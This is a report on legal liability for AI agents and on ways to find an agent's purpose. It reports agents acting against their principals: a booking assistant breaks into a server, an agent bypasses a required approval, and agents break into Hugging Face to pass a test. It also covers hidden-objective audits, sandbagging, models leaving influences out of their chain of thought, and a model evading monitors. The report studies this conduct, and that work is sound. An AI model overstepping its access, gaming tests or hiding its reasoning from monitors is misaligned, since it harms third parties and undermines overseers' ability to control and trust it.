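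The break-in was so far removed from booking a class that it is difficult to establish that it was foreseeable. A defendant generally must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but need not have foreseen how it came about. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer may never have imagined theft but could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial losses. A court might think that a cyberattack by the assistant was out of all proportion to the everyday errands for which Y offered it. Some members of the group answered that everyone knows agents are unpredictable, so their unpredictability is foreseeable. I find this too broad to be useful, because a company that has to foresee anything cannot tell which precautions to take.

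Z can make a better argument from past incidents. The group heard about a real agent that needed the head of engineering's approval to release a software fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step, much as the assistant did while Alice slept. Since IMDA published its paper in May 2026, OpenAI's agents have also broken into Hugging Face while stuck on a test. A company that now releases an agent able to operate a computer can hardly claim that nobody could have imagined it breaking into a server to get past an obstacle.

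If everyone took reasonable care and the agent broke in anyway, the victims would bear the loss. They might also bear it when somebody was careless, because the proof is in training data and code that belong to other companies. Some members of the group thought it would be nearly impossible for a claimant to find out what had gone wrong. Others thought courts could deal with this as they do with other gaps in evidence.

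### Defective products and reasonable conduct

Under product liability, Z would have to prove only that a defect in the product caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. Whether Z can bring such a claim depends on the country. Singapore's rules cover narrow categories of goods and do not extend to losses from AI, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to defective AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward. A US bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

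The assistant looks defective, because its user told it to ask before doing anything drastic and it broke into a server. A court could find it defective by comparing its behaviour with what people are entitled to expect of a personal assistant, without finding out why it behaved that way. But agents built on language models will sometimes disregard an instruction. If a single lapse is enough to make the product defective, Y in effect insures everyone against harm from its assistant.

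IMDA's group disagreed about whether that would be fair. Critics said a company that tested its agent thoroughly would be no better off than one that did not, and so would have less reason to test. Others replied that the careful company had still released something it knew to be unpredictable. The group also discussed limiting strict liability to victims within a certain number of steps of the agent. A one-step limit might cover Z but not the people who suffered identity theft.

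Some members compared the agent's unexpected behaviour to the water in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case in which a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbouring mine. The case established liability without fault for dangerous things that escape from a person's land. Other members were wary of classing AI agents as dangerous, and the label does seem a poor fit for an assistant that makes restaurant bookings.

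Ayres and Balkin (2024) offer a more general solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Rules on free speech, copyright and crime often depend on intention. AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, so people who act through them might escape these rules. Ayres and Balkin would therefore rely on objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the actor had in mind. In a summary for the University of Oxford's law blog, they add that the programs are not the responsible actors.

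In the class-booking case, the result depends on whether the court judges Y's conduct or the agent's. If it judges Y's, the test is ordinary negligence, and Y is not liable if it was careful. If it judges the agent's, Y would be liable however well it had tested the agent, because no reasonable human assistant would break into a company's servers to book a class. Y's position would then be similar to that of an employer whose employee has been careless at work. Judging the agent's conduct seems more useful when the agent makes its own plans, since the court doesn't need to identify an author of the plan or explain it. The court would still have to decide what counts as reasonable for tasks that no human does in the same way.

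### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, the day after the Senate hearing on the Hugging Face attack, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill keeps mental-state requirements but adapts them to agents. According to MeriTalk, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, would apply to an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

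The test for developers is fairly workable because it depends on what a model can do, which a developer can measure, and not on whether anyone foresaw the model's plan. If the developer of the model behind Y's assistant had test results showing it could break into servers, a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone expected it to do so for the sake of a class.

The test for operators is stranger because MeriTalk describes the agent, rather than the operator, as reckless. Y and Alice each know that they are running an assistant, but recklessness usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk. A court might find recklessness in the agent's note that this was a high-impact action, or judge the agent by an objective standard, as Ayres and Balkin would. Either approach could expose Alice to prosecution if "operator" covers consumers. The court could avoid this by requiring the operator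 to have been reckless, but it would then again have to ask what a human knew.

Murphy says the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly or face prison. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that participants at a Congressional Internet Caucus event on 13 October warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent broke the law. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal, and no federal statute dealt specifically with liability for AI agents.

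### Terms that leave the customer responsible

Companies can also settle some of these questions by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Agreeing in advance who bears a risk can be sensible. IMDA imagines a company whose agents buy goods all week and whose staff review the purchases only at the end. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any order within a week. Quoine had wanted a similar right. It stated on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this statement had never become part of its contract with B2C2.

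The people whose data leaked never agreed to Y's terms, and a contract generally binds only its parties. A disclaimer could still help Y argue that it owed them no duty of care, or a narrower one. It might also affect who ultimately pays, since Y could try to recover from Alice whatever it had to pay Z. If every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, much of the loss may fall on the person with the least power to negotiate. Singapore already limits unfair terms by statute, and the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

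A business customer that accepts sole responsibility also has to explain what the agent did. It will have the agent's instructions and perhaps its logs, but the developer keeps the model's training records. The customer would do well to ask for terms in return, such as a right to the relevant records or a promise of help with any investigation.

### Where the agent's purpose still matters

A court could give Z much of what it wants without knowing what the agent was trying to achieve. The court can reject the claim that the agent is a separate entity, decide whether Y tested the agent properly and calculate the loss. Florida's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI and Altman, also does not need to know the agents' purposes, at least for his claim under consumer protection law. According to Dickinson Wright, that law covers companies that overstate how safe their AI is. Aaron Rieke, a former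 Federal Trade Commission official, told the October panel that lawyers are pursuing companies rather than models.

The difficulty returns when a rule requires knowledge or intention that no human had, as with the mispriced chairs. It also affects causation. Suppose Y argues that Alice's instruction was too vague. The agent's chain of thought suggests that it understood the instruction and set it aside, so clearer wording would have made no difference. But a chain of thought can mislead, as IMDA also notes, so the court could be basing Alice's share of the blame on unreliable evidence.

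Y would face the same doubt if it paid Z and then claimed a contribution from the model's developer. The developer should arguably bear much of the loss if training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks regardless of obstacles, while Y should bear more of it if Y had told the assistant to secure bookings before they sold out. Both explanations fit what the agent did and wrote at midnight, and once paid, Z has no reason to help find out which is true.

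## Experiments on finding out what a model is trying to do

The company behind the midnight assistant and the developer of its model could settle their dispute more fairly if someone could establish what the assistant was trying to do. Researchers have tested how well investigators can do this. Some plant a goal or a habit in a model and see whether anyone can find it. Others influence a model's answer and check whether its chain of thought mentions the influence. Because the researchers know what they planted or how they influenced the answer, they can count how often an investigation succeeds, which a deployer investigating a real incident cannot do.

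### Auditors looking for a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to have a concealed objective, a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing the objective discovered it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

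So investigators can sometimes discover a concealed objective, at least when they know somebody has planted one. But four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it has learnt the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a less encouraging contest, in which outside access alone was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

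They used an AI agent as the investigator so that they could repeat the experiment. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and made four versions of each by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model not to admit it. Some of the 56 models, for example, subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and others try to make users emotionally attached to them. The investigator, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The table gives the results for some of the tools.

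| What the investigator could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a second model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a second model that gets the target to write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a way to alter the target's internal calculations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

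Access to a model's internals did not help much. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or altered the internal calculations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against admissions, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. This is good news for deployers, who rarely have such access. However, many deployers reach the model only through a chat interface, so they can't use the best outside tools either, and the more relevant success rate for them is 35.5%.

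Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. For the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real hidden goal would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely in training. On the other hand, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. The shop with the refund agent could also start from the bad refunds, and this investigator had no such clue.

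The scoring was generous, though. If one guess in ten is right, the shop still has to work out which one. Many of the planted behaviours are also habits rather than goals. An auditor who finds that the refund agent flatters customers has learnt something useful, but still doesn't know whether it does so to get better ratings or to end the conversation sooner.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a newer method succeeded on all seven of the AuditBench models on which the researchers validated it. They had screened thirteen models and kept only those that showed the planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Because of this selection, the result is not comparable with the 58% in the table. The method also involves retraining part of the model,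 which most deployers cannot do. But the screening is a useful precaution for any audit, because an auditor who finds nothing in a model that fails it, as six of the thirteen did, may have missed very little.

### When extra evidence misled the investigator

The investigator was less successful with two of the tools in the table than with chat alone. Petri produces conversations designed to bring out troubling behaviour, along with summaries of them. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those that had only chat. Half of them used their questions to check ideas from Petri, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself, which investigators without Petri hardly ever considered.

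The result does not confirm Kaur and colleagues' claim about explanations that arrive too early, because that claim concerns people and the investigators here were language models. But companies increasingly use AI agents to read other agents' records, as METR did with the Hugging Face transcripts, and those agents could also list their own hypotheses before seeing anyone else's summary.

Altering the target models to make them more honest also backfired, because they often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads. This is another reason to test a confession, such as the Replit agent's claim that it panicked, before acting on it.

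Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for ordinary flattery, a plausible category in Weick's terms, and stopped looking.

Other clues were useful because the investigator followed them up with an experiment. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the investigator got it to write the user's side of conversations, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Prompted by this clue, the investigator compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs.

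### Influences that the chain of thought leaves out

An organisation that can read its agent's chain of thought might look for the goal there instead of carrying out an audit. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested how far such text can be trusted. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that an expert favours a particular answer. If a model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added, the hint has probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

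*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is the most worrying result for the refund agent, because training on customer ratings could have strengthened a habit that never appears in its reasoning.

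Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and the same six types of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints that influenced it, nearly twice the earlier figure.

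Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. The definition matters a good deal, since the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6% when he classified the same answers by a second method. He also counted every switch to the hinted answer as caused by the hint, so a model that switched by chance would appear to be hiding an influence. This could distort the results most for hints that changed few answers. A deployer therefore shouldn't treat any of these percentages as the reliability of chains of thought in general. The experiments show that a model can leave out something that decided its answer, and that some models do this much more often than others.

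Disclosure also varied with the type of hint. Models disclosed 79.4% of the influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% of those presented as an expert's opinion, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own previous answer. If this carries over to agents, a chain of thought will reveal a broken rule more reliably than a wish to please, and the refund agent may well have been trying to please angry customers.

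So if the text doesn't mention a motive, that is weak evidence that the agent didn't have it. Finance has a good reason to test the ratings explanation if the refund agent writes about ratings before it pays, but learns much less if the agent writes only about the returns policy.

Many deployers see only the agent's final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, but a model told to select exactly one answer has little reason to list its influences. Either way, a shop that keeps only the messages its agent sent to customers may be discarding most of the evidence.

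### Why monitoring can still work

Monitoring requires less of the chain of thought than explaining a purpose does, because a monitoring system only has to pick up enough signs of trouble for someone to look more closely. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it does not match the model's internal computation exactly, as long as it tends to reveal behaviour that matters for safety.

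OpenAI has tested this by having a second model judge what an agent had done from its chain of thought, its actions or both, then comparing the judgements with known answers. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. According to OpenAI, the reasoning is most useful when the actions alone are ambiguous. A highly destructive action can usually be recognised as bad without it, but an agent that performs poorly in a safety test may be holding back or may lack the ability, and its actions would look the same either way.

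The reasoning of leading models also appeared fairly complete. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult tasks. The method measures how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues say developers also need to test models that are trying to evade oversight.

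*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures of monitoring even when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. For example, the refund agent might need to write down dates and amounts to work out whether a refund is due, and still not mention that the customer's anger tipped the decision. This matters because a common argument for monitoring is that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

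### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

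Astra was harder to monitor even when nobody had told it to hide anything, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter, and some were empty or nearly empty. It can also do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Most of the difference in monitorability disappeared when its chains of thought were longer, so a deployer may get a more informative record by letting the model reason for longer. Longer reasoning costs more, however, and in two of OpenAI's tests Astra remained harder to monitor even with it.

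One of these tests added a patient's opinion to health queries. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so an investigator should read both the reasoning and the answer. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as a normal way to organise code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not regard Astra's descriptions as necessarily deliberate concealment. Even so, Sol's description gives an investigator evidence of the model's purpose, while Astra's makes the workaround look like routine work.

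OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model respected safety and security restrictions better than Sol did. OpenAI now monitors both the model's reasoning and its actions whenever it uses tools, including when customers run it. This is a reasonable argument about the risk of harm, but it is less useful to a deployer that has to explain an incident after the safeguards have failed, because misbehaviour is hard to explain in a model that reveals little, even one that usually behaves well.

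The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind has described the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but still considers the model's chain of thought legible and informative.

### Measuring how strongly an agent favours an outcome

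If the reasoning is missing or unreliable, investigators can compare what the agent did with what it could have done. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, develops a test based on this idea, which first appeared in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023). The test needs three probabilities for each outcome that might be the agent's goal:

- P_agent is the probability that the agent reaches the outcome from a given situation.
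- P_max is the highest probability that any policy could achieve from there. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in every situation.
- P_min is the lowest probability that any policy could achieve.

The test combines them into an "intention quotient":

(P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose a shop wants to know whether its agent is working for high ratings, so testers pose as angry customers whose refund window has passed. The agent gets a high rating in 70% of these conversations. The best possible policy for ratings would get one in 90%, and the worst in 10%. The quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so the agent is three quarters of the way from the worst policy to the best.

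The 70% is hard to interpret on its own. If customers were so easy-going that every policy got a high rating between 65% and 75% of the time, an agent with 70% would score only 0.5, and we could infer little from that score because the agent's choices would hardly affect the outcome. Cano Córdoba calls the gap between P_max and P_min the agent's agency, which is 0.8 with the angry customers and 0.1 with the easy-going ones.

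To cover several situations, the test averages the quotients, weighting each by how much agency the agent had in that situation. This is the same as dividing the sum of P_agent − P_min over all the situations by the sum of P_max − P_min. A conversation in which the agent could change nothing therefore has no effect on the result.

Cano Córdoba demonstrates the test on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck had blocked the car's view and a puddle had made the road slippery. For the accident itself, the quotient was 0.73, but agency was only 0.18, too low to draw a conclusion. Cano Córdoba then varied the conditions, for example by making the road less slippery or removing the truck. With 20 variations added, the quotient was 0.84 and agency was 0.50. These values met the thresholds for evidence of intention, 0.75 for the quotient and 0.5 for agency.

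The verdict was correct, since Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could. A cautious driver scored 0.14, which counts as evidence that it was not trying to hit anyone because it is below the threshold of 0.25. A reckless driver that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53, which was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios. It is encouraging that the method separated the drivers, but they were simple ones built to illustrate it. Cano Córdoba describes the thresholds as arbitrary and suggests that the parties agree on them beforehand, with stricter ones where the law requires stronger proof. The refund agent's score of 0.75 would only just count as evidence.

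### What the test assumes

The method needs a model of the environment that includes everything relevant and gives the probability of each result of each action. The road scene had about 120,000 possible states, and a computer could calculate the best and worst policies exactly. Nobody can write such a model for an agent that sends e-mails and browses the web. Even for the refund agent, the shop would have to predict how customers rate a conversation. If its testers are more forgiving than real customers, the quotient will be wrong.

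Investigators also have to decide which policies to compare. The road analysis excluded cars that stopped when no pedestrian was near, because no sensible driver does that. If the shop included a policy in the comparison that gave every angry customer £1,000, P_max might rise to 1, and the agent's quotient would then fall to 0.67 even though the agent had not changed. The shop should therefore choose the policies before it sees the result.

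The test can only score goals that somebody has thought of. It will also give high scores to means and side effects. An agent that earns good ratings by paying refunds will score highly for "the customer gets money" and perhaps for "the shop loses money". To distinguish these from the goal of getting good ratings, the shop needs cases where a refund does not please the customer.

Finally, the test doesn't account for what the agent believes. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads a speed limit of 30 as 80, and so speeds in every slow zone. The test would find evidence that the car intends to speed, although it is trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba argues that the result is still useful because other road users face the same danger either way. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but the fault that needs fixing is in its vision rather than its goals. The test could make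 the opposite error with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which wanted to pass but held back flags that would have let them pass.

### What a deployer can do from outside

A shop can't calculate the best and worst policies, but it can approximate the test. It could run the agent and a few simple scripts on the same cases in a copy of its system, with invented customers and no real money. One script might always refund and another always refuse. The scripts' highest and lowest rates of good ratings would be used to estimate P_max and P_min. The true range may be wider, and an agent that beat every script would score above 1, so the shop should use the result to compare candidate goals, not as an exact measurement.

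Cases are most informative when the candidate goals would lead to different actions. Suppose the shop starts requiring a long form for each refund, while a refusal still takes one message. An agent trying to close cases fast should now refuse refunds, and one trying to get high ratings should still pay them. The table gives invented results for angry customers in such a test.

| Outcome | Lowest | Highest | Agent | Quotient |
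|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer gives a high rating | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| The case closes within five minutes | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

These results would count strongly against speed as the agent's main goal and support ratings. They would not rule out a wrong purchase date, so the shop should also make sure that every test order has the correct date. The shop would also need a fair number of conversations. With 100, the true quotient for ratings could be anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.86 because of chance alone, even if the shop knew the highest and lowest rates exactly.

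An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra for OpenAI, found references to being evaluated in the model's reasoning in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The shop can reduce this problem by basing test cases on real complaints and checking whether the same pattern appears in past logs.

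The chain of thought is still worth keeping, mainly as a source of candidate goals to test. A goal the agent declares before acting could serve the same purpose. The deployer should also record which model version it tested, since Astra and Sol differed enough that results for one may not hold for the other.

Other information can only come from the developer. Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish five things about each model:

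- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the model's design
- how easily people can read the reasoning
- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behaviour the monitoring misses
- how much the reasoning adds to what a monitor could learn from actions alone

They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published only part of this, and that most of the figures came from the companies' own private tests. A deployer choosing a model could ask for all five. The last is especially useful because it indicates how much the deployer would lose by keeping only an action log.

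## Knight Capital and the records required of trading firms

Nobody can find a language model's objective by reading its weights. A conventional trading program is easier to inspect because it follows written rules that a programmer can read line by line. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, used such a program. On 1 August 2012 the program exactly followed code from a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier, and Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes.

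### How a retired function came back

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order against the firm, traces the accident to an order router called SMARS. SMARS split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped it from sending more child orders once the parent order was complete.

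Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS so that another application could use it. This left Power Peg with nothing to stop it. Knight did not retest Power Peg, presumably because nobody used it any more.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was to replace an older function, Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, the setting on an order that activated the function. This was safe only if Knight deleted the old code from every server. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to. The same flag then activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

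The first warnings came at about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Even someone who read one and remembered Power Peg might not have worried, because they would have expected it to be disabled and might not have realised that nothing should have been calling it at all.

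Before the market opened, Knight had also received customers' orders for the opening auction. Orders carrying the flag that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which sent out child orders in rapid succession and did not stop. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. The result was 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

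### A repair that spread the fault

Senior staff soon noticed large positions building up in an internal account. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. It had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading when Knight exceeded it. The monitoring tool did not display the limit, and its reports lagged when trading was heavy.

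The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. The trouble came from the one server that lacked the new code, but in one attempted repair the team removed that code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

The SEC does not report the team's reasoning. The new code had gone into use that morning, so it was the obvious thing to suspect, and undoing the latest change is a common first repair. Blaming the new code was plausible in Weick's sense, and partly right, because the installation had gone wrong.

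The SEC lists several steps that could have prevented the accident, including a second check of the installation, proper monitoring of the e-mails and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) objects that the order cannot serve as a post-mortem, which should explain how an event happened. The objection is fair, because a list of missing precautions helps other firms avoid a similar accident but does not explain why removing good code seemed sensible to the people who did it. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the SEC never had to prove its account at trial.

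Knight had a different kind of warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. OpenAI's staff responded similarly in July 2026, when they closed the routes their agents had used and restarted the tests.

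### Readable code without a known purpose

Knight's program was as deterministic as the one in *Quoine*, but the programmer in *Quoine* could tell the court why he had chosen his fallback price. The SEC's order on Knight describes Power Peg's counter in detail but not the program's purpose, and later accounts disagree about what it was. Henrico Dolfing (2019) says Power Peg was a test program that deliberately bought high and sold low so that Knight could see how its other algorithms coped with moving prices. *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes it as a tool for market makers that renewed an order at the same price each time somebody filled it.

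These accounts suggest different lessons. If the program was built to make bad trades, it would have been dangerous on a live server even with its counter, and Knight should never have left it there. If it was a tool for market makers, it became dangerous only when Knight moved the counter, and the main mistake was failing to retest it. The SEC's findings are compatible with both accounts.

On the morning of the accident, Knight's staff needed to know that Power Peg was running and that no current business purpose required it. They had the code, and the e-mails named the function, but nobody had put this information where staff could find and use it within 45 minutes.

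The SEC could penalise Knight without settling what Power Peg was for. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to limit the risks of trading, and Knight's were not. The firm agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule also requires a written description of the controls and a yearly certificate from the chief executive. Knight's description left out important trading systems. Its certificate stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls complied, and the chief executive did not notice the difference. Even a complete description of the controls might not have recorded the purpose of each function in SMARS.

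### What European firms must record

European rules require more information about the algorithms themselves. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, a firm must notify regulators if it trades by algorithm. Its home regulator can then demand a description of its strategies, the limits on its systems and its main controls.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the detailed rules and has applied since January 2018. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must first test the algorithm, away from its live systems, to ensure that it "does not behave in an unintended manner". Testers can check this only if somebody has established what the firm intends. Several other requirements address failures like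 Knight's.

| What went wrong at Knight | What RTS 6 requires |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation | A designated person reviews each material change before it goes live, and the firm records who made it, who approved it, when and what it was |
| Staff could not trace the positions | The firm can identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order |
| Staff did not read the e-mails | Monitoring systems raise an alert within five seconds, and the firm has a process for acting on it |
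| SMARS kept sending orders | The system shuts off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff restarts it |

High-frequency traders must also record each order in a standard format and keep the record for five years. One field holds a code for the person or algorithm "responsible for the investment decision". An algorithm cannot answer to a forum, so the code is useful mainly because investigators can use it to find the people who can. Another field holds any instructions the client gave, which makes it a simple goal record.

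Labelling each order with its algorithm would have helped Knight only if the labels were correct. If Knight had based the labels on the flag, orders from the eighth server would have carried the name of the new function. Such a label shows an investigator which algorithm the firm believes is running.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, offers the most direct remedy for Knight's problem. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA expects firms to check that the total of the child orders does not exceed the parent order. The briefing is not binding, but it explains how ESMA thinks regulators should apply RTS 6.

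### Inventories and owners

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, also expects each firm to keep a single inventory of all its algorithms, as set out in its supervisory statement SS5/18 (PRA, 2018). Mondaq's *UK financial regulators respond to the rise of the robots* noted, when the statement was still a proposal, that the inventory went beyond the minimum in MiFID II. The paragraphs in the PRA's online rulebook are still dated June 2018.

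An inventory entry briefly describes the algorithm and lists its owners, its status, the dates the firm approved and retired it, the markets it may trade in and any restrictions. The owners are accountable for the algorithm's use and performance, including making sure that staff use it as intended. A separate document describes its strategy in terms that the people overseeing it can understand. Staff who did not develop the algorithms review these records at least once a year, and the PRA can ask to see them. The firm must also give a named senior manager responsibility for algorithmic trading as a whole.

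If Knight had recorded that Power Peg was retired but still on the servers, the programmers who reused Power Peg's flag in 2012 would have had a good reason to check all eight of them. The PRA also expects firms to have a process for decommissioning algorithms. But its example of a status to list is "recently retired", and a firm might well have dropped from its inventory a function it stopped using nine years earlier. A retired function should stay in the inventory until somebody has confirmed that its code is gone.

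The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms, has checked how well firms keep such records. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade on their own account. Most had complete inventories, and many described each algorithm's objective in detail. But some inventories did not name the people approved to operate an algorithm, some policies were out of date, and some firms had not made clear who was responsible for important steps in deployment. Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's response to a freedom of information request, disclosed that the FCA had used attestations (formal assurances from a firm) with two of the ten.

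The FCA's findings on record-keeping are fairly encouraging, though these are specialist firms that have had years to prepare. The FCA did not compare the firms' records with their accidents, so the review cannot show that better inventories prevent losses.

### Trading algorithms that learn

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, and ESMA notes that AI trading is not currently among the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. ESMA therefore applies the existing trading rules to algorithms that learn. It suggests that firms consider new tests after retraining an algorithm, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. It also says that algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. It does not say how a regulator should check whether such an explanation is true.

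ESMA defines a trading strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective", such as market making. A learning algorithm may pursue a different objective from the one defined. Suppose a firm lists an algorithm in its inventory as a market maker and trains it to make a profit. The algorithm might learn to place orders and then withdraw them because this moves prices in its favour, but the inventory would still list it as a market maker.

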